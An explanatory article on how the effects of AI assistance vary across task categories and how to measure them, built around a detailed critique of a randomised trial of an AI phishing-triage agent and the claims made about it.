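# How the Effect of AI Assistance Differs Between Types of Task, and How to Measure It

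## What an average effect of AI assistance measures

AI assistance means giving a worker access to an artificial-intelligence tool, or just its output, while the worker remains responsible for the result. For example, a support agent may read a suggested reply and decide whether to send it, or a radiologist may look at an X-ray alongside a program's assessment. Since about 2023, economists, computer scientists and software companies have run many studies of how AI assistance changes the speed and quality of work, and they usually emphasize one figure, such as a 15 per cent rise in output.

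An average effect of AI assistance covers many tasks, and often many workers. The tool may save time on some tasks and waste it on others. If the savings and losses roughly cancel, the average is near zero even though the tool has changed how long almost every task takes.

A *treatment effect* is the difference between an outcome with AI assistance and the outcome of the same work without it. The *average treatment effect* is its mean over all the tasks and workers in a stated population. A *task category* is a set of tasks that share some property before anyone uses the AI, such as being a refund request, and a *category effect* is the average treatment effect within one category. The *task mix* is the share of the work that falls in each category. The times below are invented and are in minutes per task.

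| Task category | Share of tasks | Without AI | With AI | Effect of AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Routine enquiry | 50% | 10 | 6 | −4 |
| Unusual complaint | 50% | 20 | 24 | +4 |
| All tasks | 100% | 15 | 15 | 0 |

The tool speeds up routine enquiries by 40 per cent and slows down complaints by 20 per cent, but a manager who saw only the bottom row would conclude that it does nothing. The difference between the two category effects, here eight minutes, is the *interaction* between AI assistance and task category. The average effect also depends on the task mix and the unit. With three routine enquiries to every complaint, the same category effects would average to a saving of two minutes instead of zero. The mean of a 40 per cent saving and a 20 per cent loss is a 10 per cent saving, so a researcher who averaged percentage changes would report a speed-up even though total working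 time does not change.

### Why nobody observes an individual effect

The table has both time columns only because its numbers are made up. In real work, an agent answers each email once, either with the AI or without it. Answering it again under the other condition would not help much, because the agent would already know the answer.

Statisticians give every task two *potential outcomes*. For an email, Y(1) is the time it would take with AI assistance, Y(0) is the time it would take without, and the treatment effect is Y(1) − Y(0). Jerzy Neyman devised the notation in the 1920s for randomised experiments, and Donald Rubin later extended it to data from outside experiments, according to *Challenges in Statistics* (2025). Only one of the two outcomes ever happens, so half of the numbers a researcher would like to have are missing. Paul Holland named this "the fundamental problem of causal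 inference" in 1986, and *Causal Inference* (2025) treats it as a problem of missing data.

The average treatment effect is easier to estimate because it equals E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)], where E is the mean over the population. This is the mean time if workers handled every email with AI, minus the mean time if they handled every email without it. Researchers can estimate the two means from different emails, so they don't need both outcomes for the same email.

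The average effect doesn't show how much individual effects vary. Suppose AI saves 20 minutes on each of three emails and adds 2 minutes to each of seven others. The average saving is 4.6 minutes per email, even though most emails took longer with AI. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) includes an exercise in constructing such an example, where the average effect is positive but fewer than half of the units benefit.

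### What random assignment makes possible

In a randomised controlled trial, researchers randomly assign tasks or workers to get AI assistance (the treatment group) or go without it (the control group). *The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments* (2016) defines such a trial as one in which the researcher controls the assignment and the assignment does not depend on any characteristic of the units being assigned.

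The second condition does the work. Write D = 1 for an email that the draw puts in the treatment group and D = 0 for one that it puts in the control group. In the treatment group researchers see Y(1), so the mean they observe there is E[Y(1) | D = 1], the mean of Y(1) among the emails with D = 1. The draw took no account of how long any email would take. Those emails are therefore, apart from chance, like all the others, and E[Y(1) | D = 1] is the same as E[Y(1)]. The same reasoning recovers E[Y(0)] from the control group. Subtracting one from the other gives

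E[Y | D = 1] − E[Y | D = 0] = E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)],

with a quantity researchers can observe on the left and the average treatment effect on the right.

Without random assignment, we can't infer E[Y(1)] from E[Y(1) | D = 1]. A trial at the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba shows why. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports on 5,940 customer-service agents, about half of whom were randomly given an assistant that suggested a diagnosis of the customer's problem and a solution. Agents could choose whether to use the suggestions. The fifth of agents with the lowest customer ratings before the trial used them in 39 per cent of their chats, and the top fifth in 18 per cent. Comparing chats in which agents used suggestions with chats in which they didn't would therefore largely compare weaker agents with stronger ones.

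The argument also holds within a category. If an email's category is settled before the draw, the draw is as random among refund requests as among all emails, so the difference between the two groups' means for refund requests estimates the category effect for refund requests. *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024), a textbook that proves both results, warns against comparing the groups within categories that depend on anything that happens after the treatment. For example, if AI assistance lets agents resolve some hard emails that they would otherwise have given up on, the resolved emails in the treatment group are harder than those in the control group, and the draw no longer guarantees a fair comparison between them.

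Researchers can unintentionally condition their analysis on something the treatment has changed. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has run trials in which programmers submit tasks and a random draw decides whether they may use AI on each. In the more recent trial, some developers were less likely to finish tasks assigned to be done without AI, and one finished none of them. Analyzing only finished tasks creates this problem because the assignment affected which tasks were finished.

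Measuring an average effect assumes that the treatment is one well-defined thing and that treating one unit does not change the outcome of another. Neither is guaranteed in office work. Some developers told METR that they worked on an unrelated task while a coding agent was running, which makes it hard to say how much time either task took. Alibaba's customer service agents had between two and three chats open at once on average, so an assistant that changes how an agent handles one chat may change how long the next customer waits. Alibaba assigned agents rather than chats to the treatment, which at least keeps all of one agent's chats in the same group.

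An experiment in which workers can decline the tool also needs a precise definition of "the treatment". Ni and colleagues estimate that access to the assistant cut the time agents needed to identify a customer's problem by 7.9 per cent, and that using its suggestions in every chat instead of none would have cut it by 27.6 per cent. The two estimates are consistent because treated agents used suggestions in about 29 per cent of their chats on an average day, and 29 per cent of 27.6 is close to 8. The first is an *intention-to-treat* effect, which compares people by whether they were randomly offered the tool, regardless of whether they used it. Lobentanzer (2026), in *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems*, points out that such estimates are typically smaller than per-use ones because they include people who do not adopt the tool. A firm deciding whether to buy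 the tool probably needs the first estimate. The second measures what the suggestions do to a chat, but only if access matters solely through use.

### Chance error

Random assignment removes systematic differences between the groups, but chance differences remain, even when a study includes everyone the researchers care about. *The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments* gives the example of ten people, five of whom receive a treatment. A researcher who records all ten results still cannot calculate the average effect exactly, because each person has two potential outcomes, one with the treatment and one without, and only one of them is observed. Ten of the twenty potential outcomes are therefore missing, and a different random assignment would have left a different ten missing.

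The *standard error* is the typical size of this chance error in an estimate. A *95 per cent confidence interval* extends about two standard errors either side of the estimate, and about 95 in 100 intervals built this way will contain the true effect. The *p-value* is the probability of getting an estimate at least as far from zero as the observed one if the true effect were zero.

METR's more recent trial included 47 newly recruited developers, whose tasks took an estimated 4 per cent less time when they could use AI, with an interval from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more. If this is a 95 per cent interval, the standard error is roughly 6 percentage points and the p-value is about 0.5. The data are therefore consistent with a useful speed-up, no effect, or a moderate slowdown. Recruiting more developers would narrow the interval, but even a very narrow interval around zero could not rule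 out two real effects cancelling, as in the invented table.

### Differences between tasks, workers, periods and outcomes

*The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments* argues that whether a finding carries over to another setting depends mostly on how treatment effects vary. These effects can vary in several ways, which are easy to confuse.

The invented table illustrates differences between tasks, and *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2024) provides a real example. It studied 5,172 customer-support agents at a software company that introduced an AI assistant in stages, without randomising who got it first. The gains were largest on moderately rare problems, where the agents had little practice but the AI system still had enough past examples to learn from.

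Comparing separate studies is a poor way to find such differences. Lobentanzer compares two programming trials. In one, freelancers with an AI coding tool wrote a small web server 56 per cent faster. In the other, METR's first, experienced developers took 19 per cent longer with AI on tasks in software projects they already knew well. Lobentanzer attributes the difference to the complexity of the task. That may be right, but the programmers and the tools also differed, and we cannot separate these explanations using the two trials alone.

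The effect of AI assistance can depend on who does the task. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that access to the assistant raised the number of issues agents resolved per hour by 15 per cent on average. The rise was 30 per cent for less skilled and less experienced agents, while the most skilled saw little change in productivity and a small fall in quality. The spread was wider at Alibaba, where access raised customer ratings by an average of 0.042 points on a five-point scale. Ratings rose by 0.81 points for the agents who had previously been rated lowest and fell by 0.28 points for those who had been rated highest. Everyone in the trial had been in the job for less than a year, so the highest-rated agents were the best among fairly new staff.

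An apparent difference between workers can actually be a difference between their tasks, because firms do not assign work at random. Alibaba's system matches customers with agents based partly on the agents' past performance, so the top agents may have received different cases. Ni and colleagues found that the recorded categories of problem were broadly similar across the performance groups. This makes a difference in cases less likely but does not rule it out, because two refund requests can differ greatly in difficulty.

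Effects also change over time, as tools improve and people learn to use them. METR measured the 19 per cent slowdown (interval 2 to 39 per cent) in its first trial, from February to June 2025. Ten of the same developers joined the trial that began in August 2025, and their tasks took an estimated 18 per cent less time with AI (interval 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more). METR thinks that developers probably are faster with AI than they were, but it calls the new data unreliable. Between 30 and 50 per cent of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI, and METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have put others off taking part. The missing tasks were probably those on which AI helps most, so the estimate more likely understates the speed-up than exaggerates it.

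The average effect also depends on which outcome is measured, because the same assistance to the same people can improve one measure and leave another unchanged. At Alibaba, agents with access to AI assistance identified the customer's problem sooner, finished chats 1.1 per cent faster and got better ratings, but customers came back with the same problem within three days just as often. Ni and colleagues suggest this is because the company's rules on what agents may offer a customer did not change. With access, the top-rated agents identified problems sooner but got lower ratings. Measures of output, such as issues resolved per hour, combine several outcomes. Issues resolved per hour can rise because each chat is shorter, because agents handle more chats at once, or because they resolve a larger share of them, and a reader cannot tell which from the total.

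### Triage, ground truth and the meaning of "true positive"

Much of the work that AI now assists comes down to a yes-or-no decision in which accuracy matters as much as time. One example is *triage*, which means sorting incoming cases into those that need action and those that a worker can close. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025), security analysts triaged emails that Microsoft employees had reported as phishing (attempts to trick the reader into giving up a password or opening harmful software). Analysts with AI help spent more time on malicious emails than analysts without it, and apparently less time on harmless ones.

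To score such decisions, researchers need to establish the *ground truth*, the correct classification of each case, independently of both the worker and the AI under test. In *Accuracy of an artificial intelligence-enabled diagnostic assistance device*, an evaluation of software that reads chest X-rays, two radiologists classified every image without seeing the software's output and settled their disagreements in a meeting. The commentary *Comparison of radiological interpretation made by veterinary radiologists* criticises a study of dog and cat X-rays for counting the AI's reading as one of the votes that determined the correct answer, which meant the AI was partly scored against its own reading.

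Even an independent ground truth contains mistakes, which affect the measured category effects as well as accuracy. If one in ten of the tasks in each row of the invented table had the wrong label, the category effects of −4 and +4 minutes would be measured as −3.2 and +3.2. Random labelling errors make a real difference between the two categories look smaller.

With the ground truth in hand, every decision falls into one of four cells:

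| | Really a problem | Not a problem |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged | True positive | False positive |
| Not flagged | False negative | True negative |

Two rates summarise the cells. *Recall* is the share of real problems that were flagged, and *precision* is the share of flags that were correct.

The table does not show who or what did the flagging, which varies in security work. Microsoft's *Alert classification playbooks* use "true positive" for a monitoring system's alert that an investigator has confirmed was caused by malicious activity. For one product, the playbooks add "benign true positive", for an alert about something suspicious but harmless, such as an authorised test of the company's defences. Bono uses "true positive" both for malicious emails that the AI called malicious and for analysts' decisions, as in the trial's main measure of productivity, true positives per analyst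 minute. If the AI clears a malicious email and the analyst catches it, that email is a false negative for the AI and a true positive for the analyst.

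## A triage trial with opposite effects on malicious and harmless emails

Bono, a Microsoft employee, ran the phishing trial to test a product the company was about to release. The product, an AI agent, reads emails reported as suspicious, classifies each one as malicious or harmless, and writes a short justification.

Bono recruited 167 professional security analysts from outside the company and asked each to classify a queue of 25 emails. The emails came from a pool of 93, drawn at random from those that Microsoft employees had reported. Expert graders established the ground truth: 11 were malicious and 82 were harmless. For each email the analysts could open a folder containing screenshots, the message text, a list of its links and pictures of the pages the links led to. A random draw put each analyst in one of three groups:

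- The control group (52 analysts) got the emails in random order, with no mention of AI.
- The aware group (56) saw the AI's verdict and justification for every email, and got the emails that the AI had flagged as malicious first.
- The blind group (59) got the emails in the same order as the aware group, but without the verdicts, the justifications or any mention of AI.

The AI classified all 93 emails correctly, so Bono planted errors to observe how analysts respond to bad advice. To make a false negative, Bono changed the AI's verdict on a malicious email to harmless and attached the justification for a similar harmless email. For example, a malicious email imitating Microsoft 365 got the justification for a genuine Microsoft 365 email. Bono made ten false negatives this way, and five false positives by flagging harmless emails as malicious.

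Every queue held four malicious emails that the AI had flagged, one malicious email that it had wrongly cleared, nineteen harmless emails that it had cleared, and one harmless email that it had wrongly flagged. The AI's precision and recall were therefore both 80 per cent, which is close to what Microsoft measures internally on large samples. Bono told the aware group that about 80 per cent of the AI's "malicious" verdicts and 95 per cent of its "not malicious" verdicts were correct.

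Pay depended equally on speed and accuracy. Analysts earned four points for each malicious email they classified correctly and one for each harmless email. Bono multiplied each analyst's percentile for accuracy by their percentile for speed and ranked everyone on the product. The top tenth received $85, the second tenth $70, the third $55, and anyone else who had made an honest effort $35. Spending longer on a doubtful email could therefore lower an analyst's pay.

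### How long the emails took

Bono published these times for the aware and control groups:

| | Malicious emails | Harmless emails | Full queue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aware group | 2.8 | 1.8 | 50.5 |
| Control group | 1.9 | 2.4 | 56.9 |
| Change with AI | +53% | −24% | −11% |
| p-value | 0.006 | 0.126 | 0.471 |

The published table labels all the times as seconds per email, which can't be right. An average over all emails has to lie between the averages for malicious and harmless ones, and 50.5 does not lie between 1.8 and 2.8. The figures do fit together if the two category columns are minutes per email and the last column is minutes for the whole queue. Each queue had 5 malicious and 20 harmless emails, so the totals should be

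aware: 5 × 2.8 + 20 × 1.8 = 50.0 minutes,

control: 5 × 1.9 + 20 × 2.4 = 57.5 minutes.

Both are within rounding of the published 50.5 and 56.9. (Rounding also explains why 2.8 looks only 47 per cent larger than 1.9.)

Read this way, analysts with the AI spent about a minute longer on each malicious email and a little over half a minute less on each harmless one. Across the queue, they spent about 5 more minutes on malicious emails and about 11 fewer on harmless ones, a net saving of about 6 minutes. The difference between the two effects is about a minute and a half per email, and a regression could estimate it directly as an interaction.

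The slowdown on malicious emails is unlikely to be due to chance, while the speed-up on harmless ones is plausible but not established. The overall saving of 6.4 minutes is very uncertain. Its p-value of 0.471 implies a 95 per cent confidence interval from roughly 24 minutes faster to 11 minutes slower.

The trial does not show that the AI's verdicts made analysts concentrate on the dangerous emails, because the aware group also saw the emails in a different order from the control group. Four of the aware group's five malicious emails were among the first five in the queue, whereas the control group met them at random points. People usually take longer over the first few items of an unfamiliar task, which alone would lengthen the times for malicious emails and shorten those for harmless ones. The aware group also had the AI's justification to read for each email. Comparing the aware group's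 times with the blind group's would separate the effect of the verdicts and justifications from that of the order, but Bono did not publish the blind group's times for malicious and harmless emails separately. The 53 per cent is therefore the combined effect of the order, verdicts and justifications.

### Accuracy when the AI was right and when it was wrong

The next table gives the share of analysts' answers that matched the AI's verdict. The control group never saw the verdicts, so its figures show how often analysts would have reached the same answer without the AI.

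| The email was | The AI's verdict | Aware group matched it | Control group matched it | p-value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Malicious | Malicious (correct) | 88% | 82% | 0.367 |
| Harmless | Harmless (correct) | 86% | 65% | 0.009 |
| Harmless | Malicious (planted error) | 54% | 48% | 0.568 |
| Malicious | Harmless (planted error) | 46% | 17% | 0.001 |

When the AI marked an email harmless, analysts tended to accept its verdict. This reduced false alarms when the AI was right, since analysts working alone wrongly flagged about a third of these emails. But analysts using the AI also missed 46 per cent of the malicious emails that it had cleared, compared with 17 per cent for analysts working alone.

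On emails that the AI flagged as malicious, neither difference is statistically clear. Bono concludes that analysts did not "rubber-stamp" these verdicts, which may be true, but the comparison is imprecise because each analyst saw only one wrongly flagged email. The 6-point difference (p = 0.568) is compatible with anything from roughly 15 points less agreement with the AI's mistake to 27 points more.

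In an average queue, the aware group caught 4 × 0.88 + 1 × 0.54 ≈ 4.1 of the five malicious emails, and the control group caught 4 × 0.82 + 1 × 0.83 ≈ 4.1. The AI improved detection of the four it flagged and worsened detection of the one it cleared, and these effects cancelled out. The whole improvement in accuracy came from harmless emails, where the aware group raised about 3 false alarms per queue and the control group about 7.

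### Whether the extra time was well spent

Microsoft has presented the longer time on malicious emails as an achievement, although taking longer over a task would normally count as a drawback. In *Microsoft Ignite 2025*, the blog post announcing the product's general release, Pinkston (2025) listed among the agent's benefits that analysts "spent 53% more time investigating real threats".

There is a reasonable argument for Pinkston's reading. Missing a phishing email usually does far more damage than wrongly flagging a newsletter, so Bono's scoring gave malicious emails four times the weight of harmless ones. Spending more time on malicious emails and less on harmless ones could therefore be worthwhile even if the total time stayed the same. Extra time can also improve judgement. *The Role of Cue Utilization and Cognitive Load*, a laboratory study of phishing recognition, notes that its participants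 had no time limit and that ample time tends to improve decisions.

Analysts with the AI spent an extra minute on malicious emails and caught no more of them, while on harmless emails they spent less time and did much better. The best evidence that the extra time helped is the rise from 82 to 88 per cent on malicious emails that the AI had flagged, which could easily be chance. If the rise is real, more of it would show up in the total with an AI that cleared fewer malicious emails by mistake. Even then, "investigating real threats" would overstate what the analysts did. They only had to decide whether each email was malicious, and did none of the work that follows in a real security team, such as finding out who else received the email and whether anyone clicked.

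### Where the 6.5-fold gain comes from

In the queues that the analysts actually worked through, the aware group found about 4.1 malicious emails in 50.5 minutes and the control group about 4.1 in 56.9. The aware group's rate was therefore roughly 11 per cent higher, whereas Bono's headline result is that analysts with the AI found 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute. The 11 per cent gain comes entirely from the difference in total time, which is uncertain.

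The larger figure is a calculation of what would happen if analysts never read the emails that the AI marks harmless. Bono calls this the "resolve-benign" protocol, and Microsoft's product works the same way. According to its documentation, the agent closes alerts it judges to be false alarms and leaves the rest open for an analyst. The aware group read every email, but Bono calculated the figure from only the emails that the AI had flagged, counting the time the group spent on them and the malicious ones it found.

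For an analyst without AI, the calculation needs the share of emails that are malicious (*p*), the share of malicious emails that the analyst catches (*TPR*, for true positive rate, another name for recall), and the average times for malicious and harmless emails (*T*ₘ and *T*ₕ). The number of malicious emails found per minute is

*p* × *TPR* ÷ [*p* × *T*ₘ + (1 − *p*) × *T*ₕ].

In the pool of 93 emails, *p* was about 0.118. The control group had a recall of 0.79 and spent an average of 0.118 × 1.9 + 0.882 × 2.4 ≈ 2.3 minutes per email. This works out to 0.04 malicious emails caught per minute, or one every 25 minutes.

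An analyst with the AI sees only flagged emails. Let π be the AI's precision, α the share of correctly flagged emails that the analyst confirms, and *T*₊ and *T*₋ the average times on correctly and wrongly flagged emails. The number found per minute is

π × α ÷ [π × *T*₊ + (1 − π) × *T*₋].

The AI made no errors on the original pool, so π is 1 and the formula reduces to α ÷ *T*₊. With α at 0.88 and the published 2.8 minutes for malicious emails, the analyst finds one every 3.2 minutes, nearly eight times the control group's rate. Bono's figure is lower, at 6.5 times, probably because the 2.8 minutes is an average over all malicious emails, including the one in each queue that the AI had cleared, while *T*₊ covers only correctly flagged emails. Bono did not publish the time for those alone. If it were about 3.3 minutes, the gain would be 6.5, and analysts would have spent only about a minute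 on the malicious email that the AI had marked harmless.

Most of the gain comes from the emails that analysts no longer read. When 11.8 per cent of emails are malicious, an analyst without AI opens about 8.5 emails for every malicious one, while an analyst who sees only the output of a perfect AI opens one. Slightly better detection raises this 8.5-fold advantage a little, but analysts also spend 53 per cent longer on each malicious email, which reduces it to 6.5-fold. Pinkston lists this extra time as a benefit, although it lowers the headline figure.

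Bono measured the contribution of the closing rule by applying it to the blind group, which saw the flagged emails first but did not know about the verdicts. The rule accounted for 83 per cent of the gain, and the verdicts and justifications accounted for the other 17 per cent. The paper's introduction attributes the 83 per cent to the agent's ability to "prioritize the queue", but putting malicious emails first saves no time if somebody still reads the rest, so this part of the gain depends on closing emails.

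The gain shrinks when malicious emails are more common or when the AI makes mistakes:

| Malicious share of emails | AI precision | Gain in malicious emails found per minute | Share of gain due to closing rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12% | 100% | 6.5-fold | 83% |
| 12% | 80% | 5.0-fold | 78% |
| 20% | 100% | 4.0-fold | 87% |
| 20% | 80% | 3.1-fold | 83% |

Bono calls the last row the pessimistic case, but its 80 per cent precision is close to what Microsoft has measured internally on large samples. For a company whose reported emails resemble Microsoft's, the 5.0-fold figure is therefore a better guide than the headline figure.

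### The malicious emails that nobody reads

The formula does not include the AI's recall. Suppose an AI flagged only one malicious email in ten and never flagged a harmless one. The analysts would still read only malicious emails, so they would find just as many per minute, and the formula would still give a 6.5-fold gain even though nine in ten malicious emails went unread. Malicious emails found per minute measures how efficiently analysts use their time, and it can improve even when the company misses most attacks.

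Bono does report recall separately. With a perfect AI, analysts under the closing rule would catch 88 per cent of malicious emails, compared with 79 per cent for the control group. With an AI whose recall is 80 per cent, they would catch 0.8 × 0.88, or 70 per cent, which is 9 percentage points below the control group. Adjusting for analysts' experience reduces this shortfall to 4 points, with a p-value of 0.497, because the least experienced analysts had higher recall and the aware group had fewer of them. Bono concludes that the productivity gain doesn't reduce protection, but the data can't support that conclusion. The estimated shortfall is larger than the 3 points or so that Bono set out to test for, and its confidence interval runs from roughly 16 points worse than the manual baseline to 8 points better.

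Microsoft's other publicised accuracy result, a 77 per cent improvement in F1 score, also depends on the closing rule. F1 is a kind of average of precision and recall that is low if either one is low. Under the rule, an analyst can raise a false alarm only on an email that the AI has flagged. The AI flagged no harmless emails in the original pool, so precision had to be 100 per cent whatever the analysts did. With an AI that is 80 per cent accurate, the improvement is 48 per cent.

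Bono argues for closing the emails that the AI clears without reading them, because analysts mostly agree with the AI about them anyway. But the aware group still caught 54 per cent of the malicious emails that the AI had wrongly cleared, and under the closing rule they would have caught none. Reading the 20 cleared emails took them about 35 minutes per queue and turned up about half a malicious email on average, so each additional catch took a little over an hour. Whether that is worth the time depends on what a successful phishing email costs the organisation and on how many malicious emails the AI clears, a number that Bono set by design in this trial.

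There is independent evidence, from other kinds of security alert, that the number can be large. Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, gave five common designs of AI agent the same underlying model and had each triage 1,247 alerts from a recorded four-day attack on a computer network. The designs wrongly dismissed between 40 and 70 per cent of the attack alerts. Often an agent had searched for related activity, found nothing and closed the alert for that reason. A new design, in which one agent challenges the proposed decision and another rules on it, missed 3.1 per cent. Nearly all the attack alerts came from two rules about web-server errors, so the exact rates may not carry over to other attacks. Still, how safe it is to close alerts unread depends on how the agent works, and a result for one kind of alert is weak evidence about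 another. Microsoft has since extended its agent, in a preview version, to some alerts about user accounts and cloud systems, which Bono's trial did not cover.

### Limits of the trial

Microsoft sells the product, designed the trial and published the results. Bono deserves some credit for planting errors that made the AI look worse and for publishing the less flattering scenarios. But the headline uses the most favourable combination in the table, and the company's publicity went further. Pinkston's post omits "per minute" and credits analysts with identifying "6.5X more malicious alerts", although they found the same number as the control group in the queues they read. Computer Weekly's *Microsoft unveils AI agents to automate security operations* repeated the claim that analysts detected malicious emails "6.5 times faster per minute".

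The trial used a small pool of emails, only 11 of them malicious. Many analysts saw those 11, but recruiting more analysts would not show whether a different 11 would have produced the same slowdown. The AI's perfect score on the malicious emails is also weak evidence of its accuracy, because an AI that catches 80 per cent of such emails would catch all 11 about one time in twelve.

The planted errors may not resemble real ones. Bono made the false negatives from emails that the AI had classified correctly, and analysts working alone caught 83 per cent of them. Real false negatives are more likely to be cleverer attacks, which people also find harder to spot. If so, analysts would catch fewer of them than they did in the trial, with or without the AI.

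Bono also dropped 13 participants who scored below 40 per cent, which Bono regarded as worse than guessing. Four were in the control group, three in the aware group and six in the blind group. The AI's help may have lifted some careless analysts over that threshold, which would bias the comparison. The bias is probably small because the aware and control groups lost similar numbers, and Bono found that the exclusions did not change the overall findings.

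For anyone interested in time, the trial's most important limit is that its task left out much of the job. Analysts in the control group took about 2.3 minutes per email, whereas Microsoft's marketing puts phishing triage at 30 minutes per alert without an AI agent and 3 minutes with one. Much of the gap between 2.3 and 30 minutes may be evidence-gathering, which Bono had done for the analysts by putting the screenshots and links in a folder. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) reports on 14 months in a university's security team, where two of the researchers worked as analysts. Judging whether an alert was a real intrusion took a small fraction of the time there, and much of a shift went on copying details from one system to another. Bono's times mostly measure that judgement. An AI that also gathered the evidence could save time on malicious and harmless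 emails alike, even if it slowed down the final decision on malicious ones.

### What a single figure from live operations leaves out

A year before the phishing trial, Microsoft published *Generative AI and Security Operations Center Productivity* (Bono, Grana and Xu, 2024), which used records from live security operations to study the adoption of a generative AI tool. It reported a single association, between adoption and a 30.13 per cent shorter average time to resolve a security incident, which held up under several ways of modelling the data.

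The three researchers acknowledge that the main weakness is that nobody randomised adoption. Organisations that buy a new AI tool early may also be hiring staff or improving their procedures, and a statistical adjustment can only remove differences that appear in the data. The researchers word their findings carefully, but Microsoft is less careful in its marketing, where it now says that organisations using the product "report" a 30 per cent reduction.

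Even if the study were randomised, its average would still mix false alarms with real incidents. The 30 per cent figure could come from the pattern in the phishing trial, from faster work on both kinds, or from closing real incidents too early. If Bono had reported the phishing trial as a single average, readers would have learned only that analysts with AI were 11 per cent faster, with a p-value of 0.471.

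*Generative AI in Live Operations* (Bono, Grana and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up, measured four outcomes instead of one: the number of alerts per incident, the chance that a closed incident is reopened, the time to classify an alert about a possible data leak, and the time to resolve conflicts between device policies. The reopening rate is useful because it can reveal incidents that analysts closed too hastily. As in the earlier study, the results are associations and do not separate real incidents from false alarms.

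## Which tasks are compared: defining categories and choosing the sample

In the phishing trial, AI assistance made analysts slower on malicious emails and apparently faster on harmless ones. These opposite effects come from sorting the emails by whether they were actually malicious. Sorting the same emails by the AI's verdict, by whether that verdict was correct, or by the analyst's decision would give different category effects.

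Random assignment makes the comparison within a category fair only if AI assistance can't change which category a case falls in. A firm can act on the effect measured for a category only if it can tell which category a case belongs to when the case arrives.

| Cases sorted by | Example of a category | Fixed before the AI affects the worker? | Known while the tool is in use? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
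| Ground truth | Emails that are malicious | Yes | Only after an investigation, if ever |
| The AI's verdict | Emails the AI flags | Usually | Yes |
| Whether the AI is right | Emails the AI wrongly clears | Usually | Only after an investigation, if ever |
| The worker's decision | Emails the analyst flags | No | Only once the worker has decided |

An email is already malicious or harmless when it is sent, so emails can safely be grouped by ground truth. But a firm can't limit a tool to malicious emails, because identifying them is the task. Effects by ground truth are more useful for explaining where the time goes and for predicting what would happen if attacks became more common.

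The AI's verdict is available at once, so a firm can base a rule on it, such as showing analysts the AI's reasoning only for flagged emails. To estimate effects by verdict, researchers also have to run the AI on the control group's emails and hide the results, as Bono did. That is harder with a chatbot, because its answer depends on what the worker asks. Workers in the control group ask it nothing, so their tasks have no verdict. Researchers could ask the chatbot one standard question about every task before work begins, although workers in the treatment group might get quite different answers to their own questions.

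Effects by verdict also generalize poorly to other settings, because each one averages over correct and wrong verdicts. Suppose AI assistance adds 60 seconds to the time spent on each email that the AI flags correctly and 20 seconds to the time spent on each one it flags wrongly. If 80% of flags are correct, the assistance adds an average of 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 20 = 52 seconds per flagged email. At a company that receives fewer attacks, a larger share of flags will be wrong. If only half are correct, the same AI adds an average of 40 seconds, even though its effect on each kind of email is the same.

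Sorting tasks by whether the AI is right separates the effect of good advice from the effect of bad advice, so studies of how people respond to bad advice rely on it. Workers can't sort tasks this way while using the tool, because a worker who knew when the AI was wrong would have little need for it.

### Why sorting by the worker's decision misleads

Comparing the average time analysts spend on correct "malicious" decisions with and without AI may be misleading, though workplace records often make it easy to do. For example, a log might record that an analyst took three minutes to mark an email as malicious.

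Suppose eight of ten malicious emails are easy and take analysts 2 minutes each, and the other two are hard and take 8 minutes each. Suppose also that the AI doesn't change the time any email takes, but leads analysts to recognise the two hard ones, which they would otherwise have passed as harmless.

| | Without AI | With AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Easy emails caught | 8 | 8 |
| Hard emails caught | 0 | 2 |
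| Mean minutes per malicious email caught | 2.0 | 3.2 |
| Mean minutes per malicious email, caught or missed | 3.2 | 3.2 |

Analysts worked at the same speed with AI and caught two more attacks, but comparing only the "true-positive decisions" would suggest that AI slowed them down by 60 per cent. The same error can also make AI look better than it is. If analysts caught all ten emails without AI, but AI led them to miss the two hard ones, the average time on caught emails would fall from 3.2 minutes to 2.0 only because they had missed more attacks.

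Dividing the time spent on all ten emails by the number caught avoids this problem. The result falls from 32 ÷ 8 = 4 minutes per catch to 32 ÷ 10 = 3.2, a real improvement because analysts catch more emails in the same time. The other calculation gives a different result because it leaves out the emails that analysts missed and the time they spent on them.

### Conditioning on consequences of the treatment

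Statisticians call anything that the treatment may have changed a *post-treatment variable*, and they call it *conditioning* when a researcher compares groups only among cases with the same value of that variable. The analyst's decision is one example. Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2018), in *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment*, write the resulting error as an extra term. With a single hidden trait *u* that affects the outcome, their formula reduces to

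apparent effect = true effect + γ × (mean of *u* with treatment − mean of *u* without),

where γ is the amount by which the trait changes the outcome, and both means cover only the cases that ended up in the category.

For the emails, let *u* be 1 for a hard email and 0 for an easy one. A hard email takes 6 minutes longer, so γ is 6. Hard emails make up 20 per cent of those caught with AI and none of those caught without it. The true effect is zero, and the extra term is 6 × 0.2 = 1.2 minutes, which equals the gap between 2.0 and 3.2 minutes.

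The extra term can be positive or negative and of any size, since it depends on traits that the researchers may not have measured. A larger sample doesn't remove it, and only narrows the confidence interval around the wrong value.

Montgomery and colleagues illustrate the problem with an imaginary trial of a civics class meant to raise voter turnout. Researchers compare only students who report little interest in politics at the end. Those who took the class and are still uninterested are the hardest to interest in politics, whereas the uninterested control students include many who would have become interested if they had taken it. The control students may therefore vote more, making the class appear to lower turnout even if it raised it.

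Even specialists often make the mistake of conditioning on a variable that the treatment could have affected. Montgomery and colleagues checked 75 articles reporting experiments in three leading political science journals between 2012 and 2014, and found that 35 did this. Nine of those 35 contained evidence that the treatment had changed the variable.

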